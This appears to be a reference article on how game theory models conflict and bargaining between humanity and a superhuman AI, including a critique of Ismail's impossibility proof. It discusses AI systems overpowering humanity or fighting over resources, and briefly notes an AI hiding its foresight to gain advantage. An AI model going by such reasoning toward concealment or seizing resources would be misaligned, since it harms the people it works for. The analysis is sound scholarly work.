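# Superhuman artificial general intelligence as an assumption in strategic analysis of human–AI interaction

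## What does it mean to assume a superhuman AGI?

Superhuman artificial general intelligence (superhuman AGI) is a hypothetical AI agent that outperforms humans at essentially all tasks. Economists, philosophers and legal scholars assume that such an agent exists when they study how humans and AI systems with different goals would act towards each other. They usually work out the consequences with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Some instead assume a human-level AGI, which has roughly the range of abilities that humans have and, in models of conflict, roughly their power. This choice affects their conclusions about war, trade and bargaining.

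Suppose humanity and an AI must divide a fixed stock of 100 units of a resource, such as land or electricity, and each wants as much as it can get. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses such divisions with the bargaining model of war, in which each side has some chance of winning the whole stock but loses something by fighting. If the chances are even and each side loses 10 units by fighting, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units to each, and both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40. If the AI's chance of victory rises to 90 per cent and the losses stay the same, war is worth 80 units to the AI and nothing to humanity, so humans can hope for at most 20 units from a peaceful split.

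The outcome also depends on other assumptions about the AI. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) describes an economy in which the stronger agent takes what the weaker one holds, so an AI that is stronger than every human and has a use for all 100 units ends up with all of them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) allows for an AI that is far more capable than humans but still depends on their labour and infrastructure. That AI has a reason to leave humans what they need to maintain both.

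### Definitions in use

In the 1960s, before the current terms were common, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Gans). The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses it for an intellect that goes far beyond human cognitive performance in nearly every domain of interest.

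OpenAI set a lower bar in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its 2026 principles give AGI less prominence, according to *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026), but scholars still use the charter's wording. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article on whether AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, Salib and Goldstein (2026) take their definition of AGI from the charter and infer that an AGI is at least as smart as a human. Read literally, the charter's definition is stronger than that in one way, because an AGI must outperform humans at more than half of economically valuable work, and weaker in another, because it could be hopeless at the rest.

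*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale of AI performance. A Level 2 system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, a Level 3 system the 90th, and a Level 4 system the 99th. A Level 5 system, labelled "Superhuman", "outperforms 100% of humans". The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. The table, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), lists several narrow systems at Level 5, including the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It lists no general system at Level 5, which Morris and colleagues call artificial superintelligence.

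The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, describes in its context paragraph what leading companies want to build as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 800 researchers and public figures had signed it when it appeared on 22 October 2025 (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar, informally characterising superintelligence as a system "more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans".

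### What the word "superhuman" leaves open

These definitions differ in which tasks they count. OpenAI's charter covers paid work, and the Statement covers cognitive tasks. A 1997 definition, included in an overview of the term by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extends to "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The inclusion of military operations matters a good deal for strategic analysis, and so does the distinction between cognitive and physical work. An AI that surpasses everyone at cognitive tasks may still need people, or robots that people maintain, to keep its power stations running.

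Breadth is also a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI systems, records the objection that the ladder of Morris and colleagues sorts systems into "narrow" and "general" with nothing in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) raise this objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and prefer five levels of generality, graded by how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are.

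The economist Mehmet Ismail takes games as his tasks. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, calls an AGI superhuman if it meets three conditions:

- there is at least one game in which it outperforms a representative human;
- there is no game in which the human outperforms it;
- experts never judge its strategy to be below average for a population of human players.

Ismail says that one side outperforms the other if it gets a strictly higher expected payoff over a contest in which the two swap roles, as chess players swap colours, no matter how many times they repeat it. He includes the third condition because a high score against one rational opponent is weak evidence of how an agent fares among many kinds of people. He admits that this condition introduces a subjective element.

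The comparison group varies as much as the tasks do. The 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI* sets its bar at the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, and in a large group the exact percentile makes a practical difference. If a million people practise a trade, about ten thousand of them are still better than an AI at the 99th percentile, but none are better than an AI at Level 5. Since no single person is the best at everything, an AI that only just passes the best human at each task is far ahead of any individual across all tasks.

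However, institutions fight wars and negotiate treaties. Humanity would face an AI through ministries, armies and companies, which would have AI tools of their own. An AI could meet the standard of Level 5, beating every chemist at chemistry and every general at tactics, and still lose to an alliance of states with thousands of specialists and last year's AI models. This is a reason to prefer a bar like that of Genewein and colleagues when the subject is conflict. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a similar bar, under which superintelligence performs intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans can". The short definitions don't specify whether the humans in the comparison may use AI themselves. Ismail settles this in the humans' favour by letting his human player read the AI's source code and copy its strategy at any point in the game.

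Definitions also differ in how far the system must exceed humans. A system slightly better than the best human "outperforms 100% of humans", but it would not meet Good's "far surpass" or the Statement's "significantly", neither of which gives a number. *Keep the Future Human* allows the lead to be in generality or speed rather than quality of thought, so an AI that reasons like a competent lawyer but a hundred times faster might qualify. How much the margin matters depends on the model. In Gans's model, the stronger agent takes everything the weaker one has, however small its advantage. In Goldstein's bargaining model, a slight advantage shifts the odds of victory slightly, and the range of acceptable splits shifts accordingly.

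"An AI" may be one agent or a very large number of them. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player. They argue that this "may not be a simplification at all", because millions of copies with identical goals that can coordinate would act as one decision-maker, and because the first AGI might draw investment away from rivals. Goldstein's own paper covers a lone superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, and a union, corporation or government of AIs that differ from each other. In his view, the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents. Mohseni also begins with a single AI party, but in one part of his analysis he divides it into variants, and those that keep more resources for themselves multiply faster. An analyst who assumes one agent therefore makes the large and easily overlooked assumption that the AIs do not compete with each other.

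### Capability and power

Capability is how well an agent performs tasks. Power is its ability to bring about outcomes against opposition, which depends on resources and position as well as capability. For example, a brilliant strategist in prison is highly capable but has little power.

Gans explicitly separates an AI's intelligence from its strength. His AI has the goal of producing paperclips, as in a thought experiment of Bostrom's, and in the basic version of the model it is already stronger than every human. But Gans points out that a newly activated AI would have no special means of taking resources from others or protecting its own, so in a later version its strength starts at zero. Its intelligence helps it gain strength, but it also needs resources to do so, and it has to take them from the weakest humans before it can challenge stronger ones.

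Mohseni separates the AI's capability from its independence. Capability, κ, is the AI's output per unit of resources. Independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps if humans no longer get enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose κ is 1,000 and the AI holds nine-tenths of all resources. If the remaining tenth is enough to sustain the human side, the AI produces 900. If it is not enough, and θ is 0.2, the AI produces 180. Other variables represent the AI's bargaining power (patience, speed of action, ability to commit itself) and what each side loses if bargaining breaks down. Mohseni assumes that the AI's position improves on all these counts as its capability grows, and he acknowledges that his model does not prove this.

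Salib and Goldstein distinguish capability from power less clearly. They sort AI systems by power: humans can reliably control a low-power system, a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, and moderate-power systems lie in between. But they then describe moderate power in terms of capability, as roughly human-level "albeit with large error bars in both directions". They add that even a superintelligent AI might not count as high-power, because humans could remain economically useful to it. This does not quite follow from their definition. Unless the AI needs human help to win, the usefulness of humans affects whether it would want to overpower them, not whether it could. They show the difference between capability and power more clearly when they remark that an AI less clever than a human can still copy itself instantly and work around the clock, since such an AI could be more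 powerful than its intelligence suggests.

### Premise and forecast

A working premise is a proposition that someone reasons from without claiming that it is true or even likely. Ismail treats superhuman AGI as a working premise. He calls its existence "obviously a theoretical assumption" and makes no claim about whether or when anyone can build such a machine. He wants to find out which other assumptions are compatible with it, so a reader who does not expect such a machine this century can still accept every step of his proof.

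Genewein and colleagues extrapolate the growth of computing. They multiply three yearly factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold increase a year. If that rate held for a decade, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold. Data on chips or spending can be evidence against this conditional forecast but not against Ismail's theorem, though they may well affect how much anyone should care about the theorem.

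In practice, forecasts influence the choice of premise. Salib and Goldstein concentrate on moderate-power AI partly because they expect such systems to dominate in the short and medium term. Evidence about the pace of AI progress could undermine that prediction. Goldstein also leaves out much stronger AIs because he thinks his method does not apply to them. Strategic models of conflict, he writes, "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". Evidence about the pace of progress would not undermine this second reason, which depends on whether a conflict between very unequal parties is still a strategic problem.

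### The game theory

A *player* is any party whose choices affect the outcome. Most models of human–AI conflict have two players and treat humanity as one decision-maker, just as a historian might write that France declared war.

A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is by a player's own standards. Suppose each unit is worth 1 to the player who gets it. If the AI gets 40 of the 100 units and humanity gets 60, and neither cares about the other, their payoffs are 40 and 60. Alignment, the degree to which the AI's goals give weight to human interests, changes the AI's payoff from the same split. Mohseni models the AI's payoff as a weighted average of its own share and humanity's, with weight α on humanity's share. At α = 0.25, the 40–60 split is worth 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45 to the AI.

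A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Suppose humanity and an AI each submit a sealed claim. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. If the AI claims 70, humanity's best response is to claim 30. A strategy is *dominant* if it is a best response to everything the other player might do.

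In an *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In the envelope game, claims of 70 and 30 are an equilibrium, but so are 50 and 50 or any other pair that adds up to 100, so an equilibrium does not have to be unique or fair. Strategies may involve chance. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick at random, choosing each move a third of the time.

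*Backward induction* solves a game from its last move to its first. In a simple example, the AI proposes a split of some whole units, humanity accepts or refuses, and refusal leaves both with nothing. Humans who care only about units do better with 1 than with 0 at the last move, so an AI that reasons backwards offers them 1. The result is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's from every point of the game onwards. Ismail's argument relies on a longer example, the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or continue while the total at stake grows. The player with the last move gains by stopping, so the player before foresees this and stops earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so the first player stops at once.

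In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. *General-sum games* also include those in which both sides can gain or both can lose. Competition over a fixed stock of 100 units is general-sum if fighting would destroy 20 of them, because both sides can end up worse off. In *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, Ismail (2024) holds that an AI should be called "general" only if it is superhuman in general-sum games too. The difficulty, he told King's College London for *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), is that "winning" has no clear definition in such games.

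The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100 units, and failure would leave humans with 20 and the AI with 40. The standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here it divides the remaining 40 units equally, so humans finish with 40 and the AI with 60. In a version with unequal bargaining power, if the AI's power is 0.75 and that of humans is 0.25, the AI gets 30 of the remaining 40 units and humans finish with 30.

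Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement point from the *no-interaction baseline*, which is what each party would have if the other did not exist. If humans lived on 50 units before the AI arrived, the agreement that gives them 40 is peaceful and better for them than no agreement, but it still leaves them poorer than before. Their protection in such a bargain is *leverage*, meaning whatever the weaker party can withhold from the stronger one or the losses it can impose on it.

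A *credible commitment* is a promise that the other side has reason to believe, because whoever made it either cannot break it or would not gain by breaking it. For example, a buyer can trust a seller whom a court would punish for cheating. Now suppose an AI promises to leave humans 50 units next year, when it will be strong enough to take 80 for itself and no court will be able to stop it. Humans who foresee this may prefer to act now, even though both sides would have liked the deal to hold. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

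### What five models assume

Superiority means something different in nearly every model that recurs in this literature. Ismail's AI is superior at playing games but has no resources or weapons outside them. Gans's AI has superior power, and its intelligence matters mainly as a way to gain more. Goldstein, both alone and with Salib, bases the argument on AIs that humans could plausibly resist, while Mohseni varies the AI's capability and asks what else has to vary with it. We therefore can't assume that a finding about "more capable AI" in one model applies to another without checking what the AI is better at in each.

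| Model | What the AI is like | The human side | One AI or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail | Outperforms the human in at least one game; the human outperforms it in none; experts never rate its play below average | One rational human with access to the AI's strategy | One program |
| Salib and Goldstein | At least moderate power: some chance of evading or ending human control | Humanity as one player | All AIs as one player |
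| Goldstein | Human-level power | Humanity, including its states | A single agent, a swarm or a government of AIs |
| Gans | Stronger than every human; in a later version strength starts at zero and costs resources | Individuals of unequal strength who cannot form coalitions | One AI, which can switch on others |
| Mohseni | Capability and independence from humans as separate variables | The human population as one party, in places as several groups | One party, in places a population of variants |

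## Can an AI outperform humans in every game?

Most models of human–AI conflict assume a more capable AI and describe what it would do. Ismail offers a proof that, under certain conditions, a superhuman machine could not exist. He circulated the proof in September 2022, revised it in November 2023 and published it in *Mathematical Social Sciences* in 2024. It concerns contests between one human and one machine in games of perfect information, where the players take turns and see every earlier move, as in chess. Ismail argues that any three of his four assumptions about these contests can be true together, but not all four.

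### The four assumptions

The first assumption is that the machine is superhuman, which means that it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human outperforms it in none, and it does not play below average. The third condition at first relied on experts' judgement. In 2023 Ismail replaced their judgement with a payoff threshold. In every game, there must be some human strategy against which the machine earns at least the average payoff of people who play that game. He wants to exclude a machine that stays ahead of its opponents by lowering both sides' payoffs.

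The second assumption is that the human has access to the machine's strategy. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move, or a probability for each possible move, at every position that could arise. Ismail lets the human read and copy this plan, but not alter the machine's code or computing power. If the plan involves chance, the human knows the probabilities but not which move the machine will end up making.

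Third, the human is rational, and so always plays a best response to the machine's strategy. The machine's payoff does not matter to them.

The fourth assumption, strategic unpredictability, is that the human is free to do something other than what the machine predicts. Ismail originally called this "Freedom of the Mind". He wanted to exclude a machine that predicts the human's choices by making a digital clone of the human's brain.

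### A game in which people cooperate

The proof needs only one game in which the four assumptions contradict each other. Ismail uses the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal devised, with payoffs from a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If player 1 stops at their k-th turn, player 1 gets 2k and player 2 gets 2k − 1. If player 2 stops at their k-th turn, player 1 gets 2k − 1 and player 2 gets 2k + 2. Each player has up to five turns, so the game has ten decision points, or nodes. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

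| Turn | If player 1 stops | If player 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 3, 6 |
| 3 | 6, 5 | 5, 8 |
| 4 | 8, 7 | 7, 10 |
| 5 | 10, 9 | 9, 12 |

If nobody ever stops, player 1 gets 12 and player 2 gets 11.

At the last node, player 2 gets 12 by stopping and 11 by continuing, so backward induction leads player 1 to stop on the first turn, and the players get 2 and 1. Both would get more if the game ended on player 1's second turn or later.

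People seldom play this way. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) reviewed the experiments on the centipede game and found that people cooperate often, except under certain extreme conditions. According to Ismail's summary, players mostly stop at the first opportunity when the total at stake is constant. When the total grows, most of them continue at first, and they tend to stop later in longer games. In the reviewed games with payoffs like those above, the lowest average stopping point was 40 per cent of the way through. Ismail infers from this that people's average payoff in a game with m nodes is above 0.8m − 0.5, which is 7.5 for ten nodes, and he uses this as his standard for the machine.

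A superhuman machine must be able to reach that average. Suppose it is player 1 and stops at the first node with probability above 0.75. It gets 2 if it stops there and at most 12 otherwise, so its expected payoff is less than 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5, whatever the human does. To reach the average, it must therefore continue at the first node with probability at least 0.25.

A human who knows the machine's strategy can exploit it. Suppose the machine plans to stop at its fourth turn in either role. When the human is player 1, they stop at their own fourth turn, just before the machine would, and get 8 to the machine's 7. When the human is player 2, they stop at their third turn and get 8 to the machine's 5. Over the two games, the human wins 16 to 12. Ismail concludes that a human who plays a best response always outscores the machine, which contradicts the assumption that no human outperforms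 the machine in any game.

### Giving up one assumption

Ismail then drops the assumptions one at a time. If the machine need not be superhuman, its play is unrestricted and no contradiction arises. If the human doesn't have access to the machine's strategy, they have to guess it, and may guess wrong and lose. An irrational human may know the machine's strategy and still choose badly.

The result is less clear without unpredictability. The machine might then work out exactly what the human will do and respond to it, but the human can still read the machine's strategy. Ismail says that one could outguess the other, perhaps depending on the machine's computing power. He also speculates that if the brain works by quantum mechanics, the theorem that forbids copying arbitrary quantum states might prevent a machine from reproducing the brain. In each of these cases, he shows only that his argument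 for the human's victory no longer holds, without constructing a machine that passes all three parts of his definition in every game.

He also recommends that policymakers control access to certain human data, so that people remain unpredictable, and give selected policymakers and AI researchers access to research on superhuman machines. The 2022 version went further, calling for strict regulation of digital brain cloning, a ban on access to human brains by a hypothetical superhuman AI, and wide, if not public, access to AI research.

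These measures would give people much less knowledge of the machine than the theorem requires. The human in the proof knows the machine's exact strategy during play, whereas someone who has read the research behind a system, or even its code, may have little idea what it will do next. The recommendations also assume that preventing such a machine is desirable. In his comments to King's College London, Ismail left policymakers to decide how far this would be in society's interest.

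### Testing the proof

The theorem seems to have drawn no published reply. In March 2025 the economics database EconPapers listed no citations of Ismail's journal article. The calculations below are not Ismail's, but they use the definitions and payoffs in the November 2023 preprint. They would need to be redone and checked against the proof in the journal before anyone relies on them.

The doubtful step is the claim that a best-responding human always gets more than the machine. Ismail supports it by noting that whichever player stops gets the larger payoff. That is enough if the machine follows a fixed plan, because a human who knows the plan can stop first. But his definitions also allow the machine to randomise. The human may then do best by continuing and accepting the risk that the machine will stop and get the larger payoff.

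Suppose that the machine is player 2 and continues at every turn except its fourth, where it stops with probability 1/2. If the human stops at their fourth turn, just before the machine's, they get 8. If they wait until their fifth turn, their expected payoff is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5. If they never stop, it is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 12 = 9.5, the highest they can achieve. The machine's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 11 = 10.5, so on average it finishes ahead of a human who knows its strategy and makes the best possible reply.

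Now suppose the machine is player 1 and always continues, except that it stops with probability 0.75 at its fourth turn. The human can get 8 by stopping at their third turn, but does slightly better by waiting until their last turn, for an expected payoff of 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 12 = 8.25. The machine's expected payoff is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 9, which is also 8.25.

| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human is player 1 and gives the best reply | 9.5 | 10.5 |
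| Human is player 2 and gives the best reply | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Total over both games | 17.75 | 18.75 |
| Total if the human stops at the first chance in both | 6 | 2 |

The machine passes Ismail's other tests in this game. It never stops at the root, and it earns more than 7.5 in both roles. Ismail's proof also rules out a best response to the human's strategy, and the machine does not play one. As player 2, for example, it could have earned 12 by waiting until its last turn to stop.

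The last row of the table matters because Ismail changed his definition of outperformance. In 2022 he compared the payoffs from the strategies the two sides actually play. By that standard, the rational human does not outperform this machine, and the step in the proof fails. In 2023 he required only that the human have *some* strategy that yields more than the machine gets. The human can stop at the first chance in both roles, getting 2 as player 1 and 4 as player 2, while the machine gets 1 each time.

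This rescues the theorem's conclusion but makes most of its assumptions unnecessary. If the machine stops at the root with probability p, a human who always stops at the first chance totals 6 − 3p and the machine totals 2 + p. The human is ahead unless p is 1, and a machine that always stops at the root gets only 2, well below average. On the 2023 definition, no machine can be superhuman in Ismail's sense, whether or not the human is rational, is unpredictable, or knows the machine's strategy. His claim that any three of the four assumptions are consistent would therefore be false. A rational human would not choose the winning strategy, because it gives up 11.75 of the 17.75 they could have had.

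The figure of 7.5 also looks like a slip. Forty per cent of the way through a ten-node game is the fourth node, where player 2 takes their second turn. Stopping there gives payoffs of 3 and 6, an average of 4.5. Ismail's formula gives the payoffs at player 1's fourth turn, which is the seventh node. With the corrected figure, the argument about the root still holds at ten nodes, but only narrowly, because a machine that stops at the root more than three-quarters of the time gets strictly less than 4.5. The argument fails for games of six or eight nodes, which the preprint also covers.

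None of this shows that a machine could satisfy all four assumptions. Ismail suggests that the proof would extend to other games in which cooperation matters, and one of those games might produce the contradiction.

Chess may already be a game in which an AI cannot outperform the human Ismail assumes, who can find an exact best reply to any strategy in any game, however large. Against a chess engine, this person would find and exploit every weakness in its play, much as amateurs have beaten very strong Go programs with a tactic that another program discovered. If the two swapped colours between games, only a machine that played perfectly could avoid losing the match. But Ismail's machine has finite computing power, and he accepts that it may miss the best strategy in very large games. Because he gives the human an ability that no real person has and withholds it from the machine, a proof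 along these lines would have little bearing on contests between machines and real people.

Playing rationally also tends to make the human predictable. A machine that knows its own strategy, and knows that the human always chooses the best reply, can usually work out what the human will do. In the example above, it could foresee that the human would never stop as player 1. The human could surprise it only by accepting a lower payoff.

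### Beating an opponent and doing well

A human who stops immediately in both games beats the machine by 6 to 2. A human who plays the best replies loses by 18.75 to 17.75 but earns almost three times as much as the first. Which of them played better depends on whether the goal is to outscore the machine or to earn as much as possible.

This problem does not arise in zero-sum games. One player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so a player's lead is twice their own payoff, and increasing one increases the other. A chess player who wants to do well will therefore choose the same moves as one who wants to beat the opponent. Amir, Evstigneev and Potapova (2021) recount in *Unbeatable Strategies* that early game theorists mostly looked for ways to win. In 1921, for example, the mathematician Émile Borel asked whether some method of play would make whoever used it superior to everyone who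 did not. The concept of equilibrium displaced this aim in the 1950s, when economists took up games that were not zero-sum.

Amir and colleagues call a strategy unbeatable if its player never gets less than the rival, whatever the rival does. They also construct a game in which an unbeatable strategy is a terrible choice. The first of player 2's three strategies yields −1, 1 or 2, depending on player 1's move, while player 1 gets −3, 0 or 1, so player 2 is always ahead. Player 2's second strategy would yield more against each of the same moves (1, 6 or 4), but it is not unbeatable, because player 1 gets 3 when player 2 gets 1. Amir and colleagues call the first strategy's success a "Pyrrhic victory".

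It can make sense to accept a smaller gain to get ahead of a rival. Amir and colleagues point to evolutionary biology, where an organism's success depends on how many offspring it leaves compared with its rivals, and to models of financial markets in which investors survive by keeping a share of total wealth. A lead could also matter between humans and an AI if the units they earn now will later help decide a war. If no such conflict is coming, it makes little sense for humans to give up almost 12 units to have more than the AI.

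A definition of "superhuman" based on outperforming others therefore treats every game as a contest to earn more than the other players. Ismail's third condition partly corrects for this by comparing the machine's payoff with what people typically earn. But his definition still excludes a machine that anyone outperforms, even though a very successful player in a game that rewards cooperation may often earn less than its partner.

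His own work on game theory includes an example of this. Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, describes a game in which two players choose at the same time, player 1 a row and player 2 a column. Where their payoffs differ, player 1's comes first:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 each | 100 and 105 | nothing for either |
| Middle | 105 and 100 | 95 each | 0 and 210 |
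| Bottom | nothing for either | 210 and 0 | 5 each |

Player 1 can guarantee getting at least as much as player 2 by choosing Bottom, and player 2 can do the same by choosing Right. If both do this, they get 5 each, and this is the game's only equilibrium. If they choose Top and Left instead, they get 100 each. Player 1 could then gain 5 by switching to Middle, or player 2 by switching to Center, but the other player would still get 100. If player 1 chooses Top, player 2 can reduce player 1's payoff only by choosing Right, which would leave player 2 with nothing.

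Ismail recommends Top and Left using a criterion he calls *optimin*. For each pair of strategies, he finds the least each player could get if the other either kept to the pair or left it for a higher payoff. He then looks for a pair where neither player's minimum can rise without lowering the other's. In *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), he turned the idea into a benchmark for AI systems. Players achieve "super-Nash performance" if each gets more than in equilibrium, even when the other makes a profitable switch. According to his *Super-Nash Performance* (2025), every equilibrium has a corresponding optimin that guarantees super-Nash payoffs. Ismail, who now uses the name Mehmet Mars Seven, explains on his website that this means payoffs at least as high as those in the equilibrium, so there may be no improvement in a given game.

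King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* (2025) presents the benchmark as a definition of success for AI where winning has no clear meaning. However, the benchmark assesses a pair of strategies, so by itself it cannot show which player is more capable. For example, if a highly capable machine and an ordinary person play Top and Left, both get 100.

Comparing players in the same role would be simpler. An experimenter could have the machine play as player 2 against a large sample of people, then have humans play as player 2 against the same sample. If the machine averaged 11 in the centipede game and the best human averaged 10, the machine would be superhuman at that game, even if its partners averaged 12. The result would depend on who was in the sample, so anyone using this definition would have to specify both the people the machine played with and the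 people it surpassed.

The study of conflict may not need a claim about every game. Ismail compares his definition with an assumption in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game that it is possible to win. This is weaker than Ismail's assumption, since it allows for exceptions and does not apply to games without a winner. Even if Ismail's theorem is right, it does not contradict the weaker assumption, because the human in the theorem never plays suboptimally. Actual people and governments do, and an AI that is better at war than they are could defeat them without being better at everything else.

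## Does the more capable player get the better deal?

A more capable AI would not necessarily out-negotiate people, even though it would beat them at chess, because some abilities that always help in chess can hurt in a negotiation. A player who foresees the other side's choice may get less than one who doesn't, and a player with fewer options may get more. Much depends on which side can make a demand and stick to it.

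### Foresight as a handicap

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or drive straight on. Brams (2007), in *Superior Beings If They Exist, How Would We Know?*, uses it to ask how an ordinary person would fare against an omniscient being. The payoffs are ranks, from 4 for a player's best outcome to 1 for the worst. With an AI in place of the omniscient being, and the human's payoff listed first, the game looks like this:

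| | AI swerves | AI drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Human swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Human drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the AI can foresee the human's choice, and the human knows it. If the human swerves, the AI will drive straight and get 4, leaving the human with 2. If the human drives straight, the AI will swerve, because 2 is better than 1. The human therefore drives straight and gets 4, while the AI gets 2.

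Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience and identifies five other games in which it arises. The paradox depends on the human knowing about the AI's foresight. A cautious human who didn't know might swerve, and the AI would then get 4, so an AI with this foresight has a reason to hide it.

Foresight has the same effect as moving second, which is a disadvantage in Chicken but an advantage in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who knows the opponent's move wins every round. Foresight never hurts in zero-sum games, because the AI could ignore its prediction and play its equilibrium strategy, which guarantees it at least its equilibrium payoff on average whatever the human does. Foresight can also help people who want to help each other. Two friends may miss each other at dinner because each goes to the restaurant that the other prefers. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) calls this the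 paradox of altruism and argues that an omniscient player could not make this mistake.

Dividing a resource is more like Chicken than like rock-paper-scissors. In the game of sealed claims to 100 units, if the AI knows the humans' claim, humans can claim 99, and the AI's best response is to claim 1.

In practice, humans would be unwise to rely on this, because they would have to be right about the AI's foresight and the AI would have to care only about its payoff in this one game. An AI that expected many such encounters might prefer to let one fail, so that humans would claim less in future. Brams proposes a solution in which the players can keep changing their choices in turn, but he finds cases where this doesn't help. He also gives his superior being other powers, such as the ability to keep moving after the other player has to stop. Of the 57 games in his appendix, he lists 31 in which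 no kind of power is effective. He describes his results as conceptual guides, without empirical support.

### Weakness as a bargaining strength

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that bargaining power often comes from the ability to bind oneself, and that a weak party may find this easier than a strong one. A driver in the game of Chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it. Similarly, a negotiator whose parliament will reject anything less than 60 units can truthfully say she cannot accept 50. The other side would know that a dictator in her place could accept 50.

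Schelling also remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. A highly capable AI could have the same problem. If humans expect the AI to find its best response to any situation they create, they have a reason to create one in which its best response is to give way.

However, such a constraint works only if the other side can see it and cannot remove it. A persuasive AI might be able to remove it by changing the parliament's mind. The deal must also be better for the other side than no deal. If the AI would get the equivalent of 45 units by fighting, and the parliament insists on 60 of the 100 units, the AI is left with only 40 and will fight.

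Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, proved a related result, which they called "the tyranny of the weak". In their model, two players play the same game repeatedly. One has unlimited reasoning power, and the other can use only strategies that a connected finite automaton could carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move helps determine its next state. It is connected if the opponent can steer it from any state to any other, so no mistake by the opponent can trigger a permanent punishment.

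Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player then has a dominant strategy. Roughly, this player can experiment until they understand the machine, then play the best response to it for ever. The experiments don't reduce the player's overall payoff, because only long-run payoffs count. In some games, the limited player can exploit this strategy and "blackmail" the other by choosing a machine to which the best response is to give way. In repeated Chicken, for example, the limited player can choose a machine that always drives straight. The unlimited player eventually recognises the pattern and then swerves in every round.

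The result is the opposite in repeated zero-sum games, where the unlimited player can push the limited player's long-run payoff down to the minimum it can guarantee. This holds even if the limited player may choose any finite automaton, connected or not. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a machine that never randomises will eventually lose every round, because a good enough observer can learn to predict it.

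A government bound by a rigid constitution only loosely resembles one of these automata. Governments can abandon their strategies, and humans might not survive the AI's experimentation. The blackmail also works only if the AI follows its dominant strategy. If it could bind itself in advance to refuse such demands, even when refusing would leave it worse off, humans would have no reason to make them.

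### Patience, speed and information

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of haggling is one account of how a more capable AI might do better. Two players take turns proposing a split until one accepts the other's proposal. Both prefer to get their share sooner, and each has a level of patience, d, between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a unit received in the next round is worth 0.9 of a unit received now. Each player knows the other's level of patience as well as their own.

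Let x be the share that player 1 asks for when it is their turn to propose, and y the share that player 2 asks for. Player 2 can refuse player 1's offer and get y in the next round, which is worth d2·y now. Player 1 must therefore leave at least that much, so 1 − x = d2·y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1·x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

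If the AI has patience of 0.99 and the humans have 0.9, an AI that proposes first gets 0.1/0.109 of the total, or about 92 of 100 units, and the humans accept at once. If the humans propose first, the AI still gets about 91. If both sides have patience of 0.99, the AI's share as first proposer falls to just over 50.

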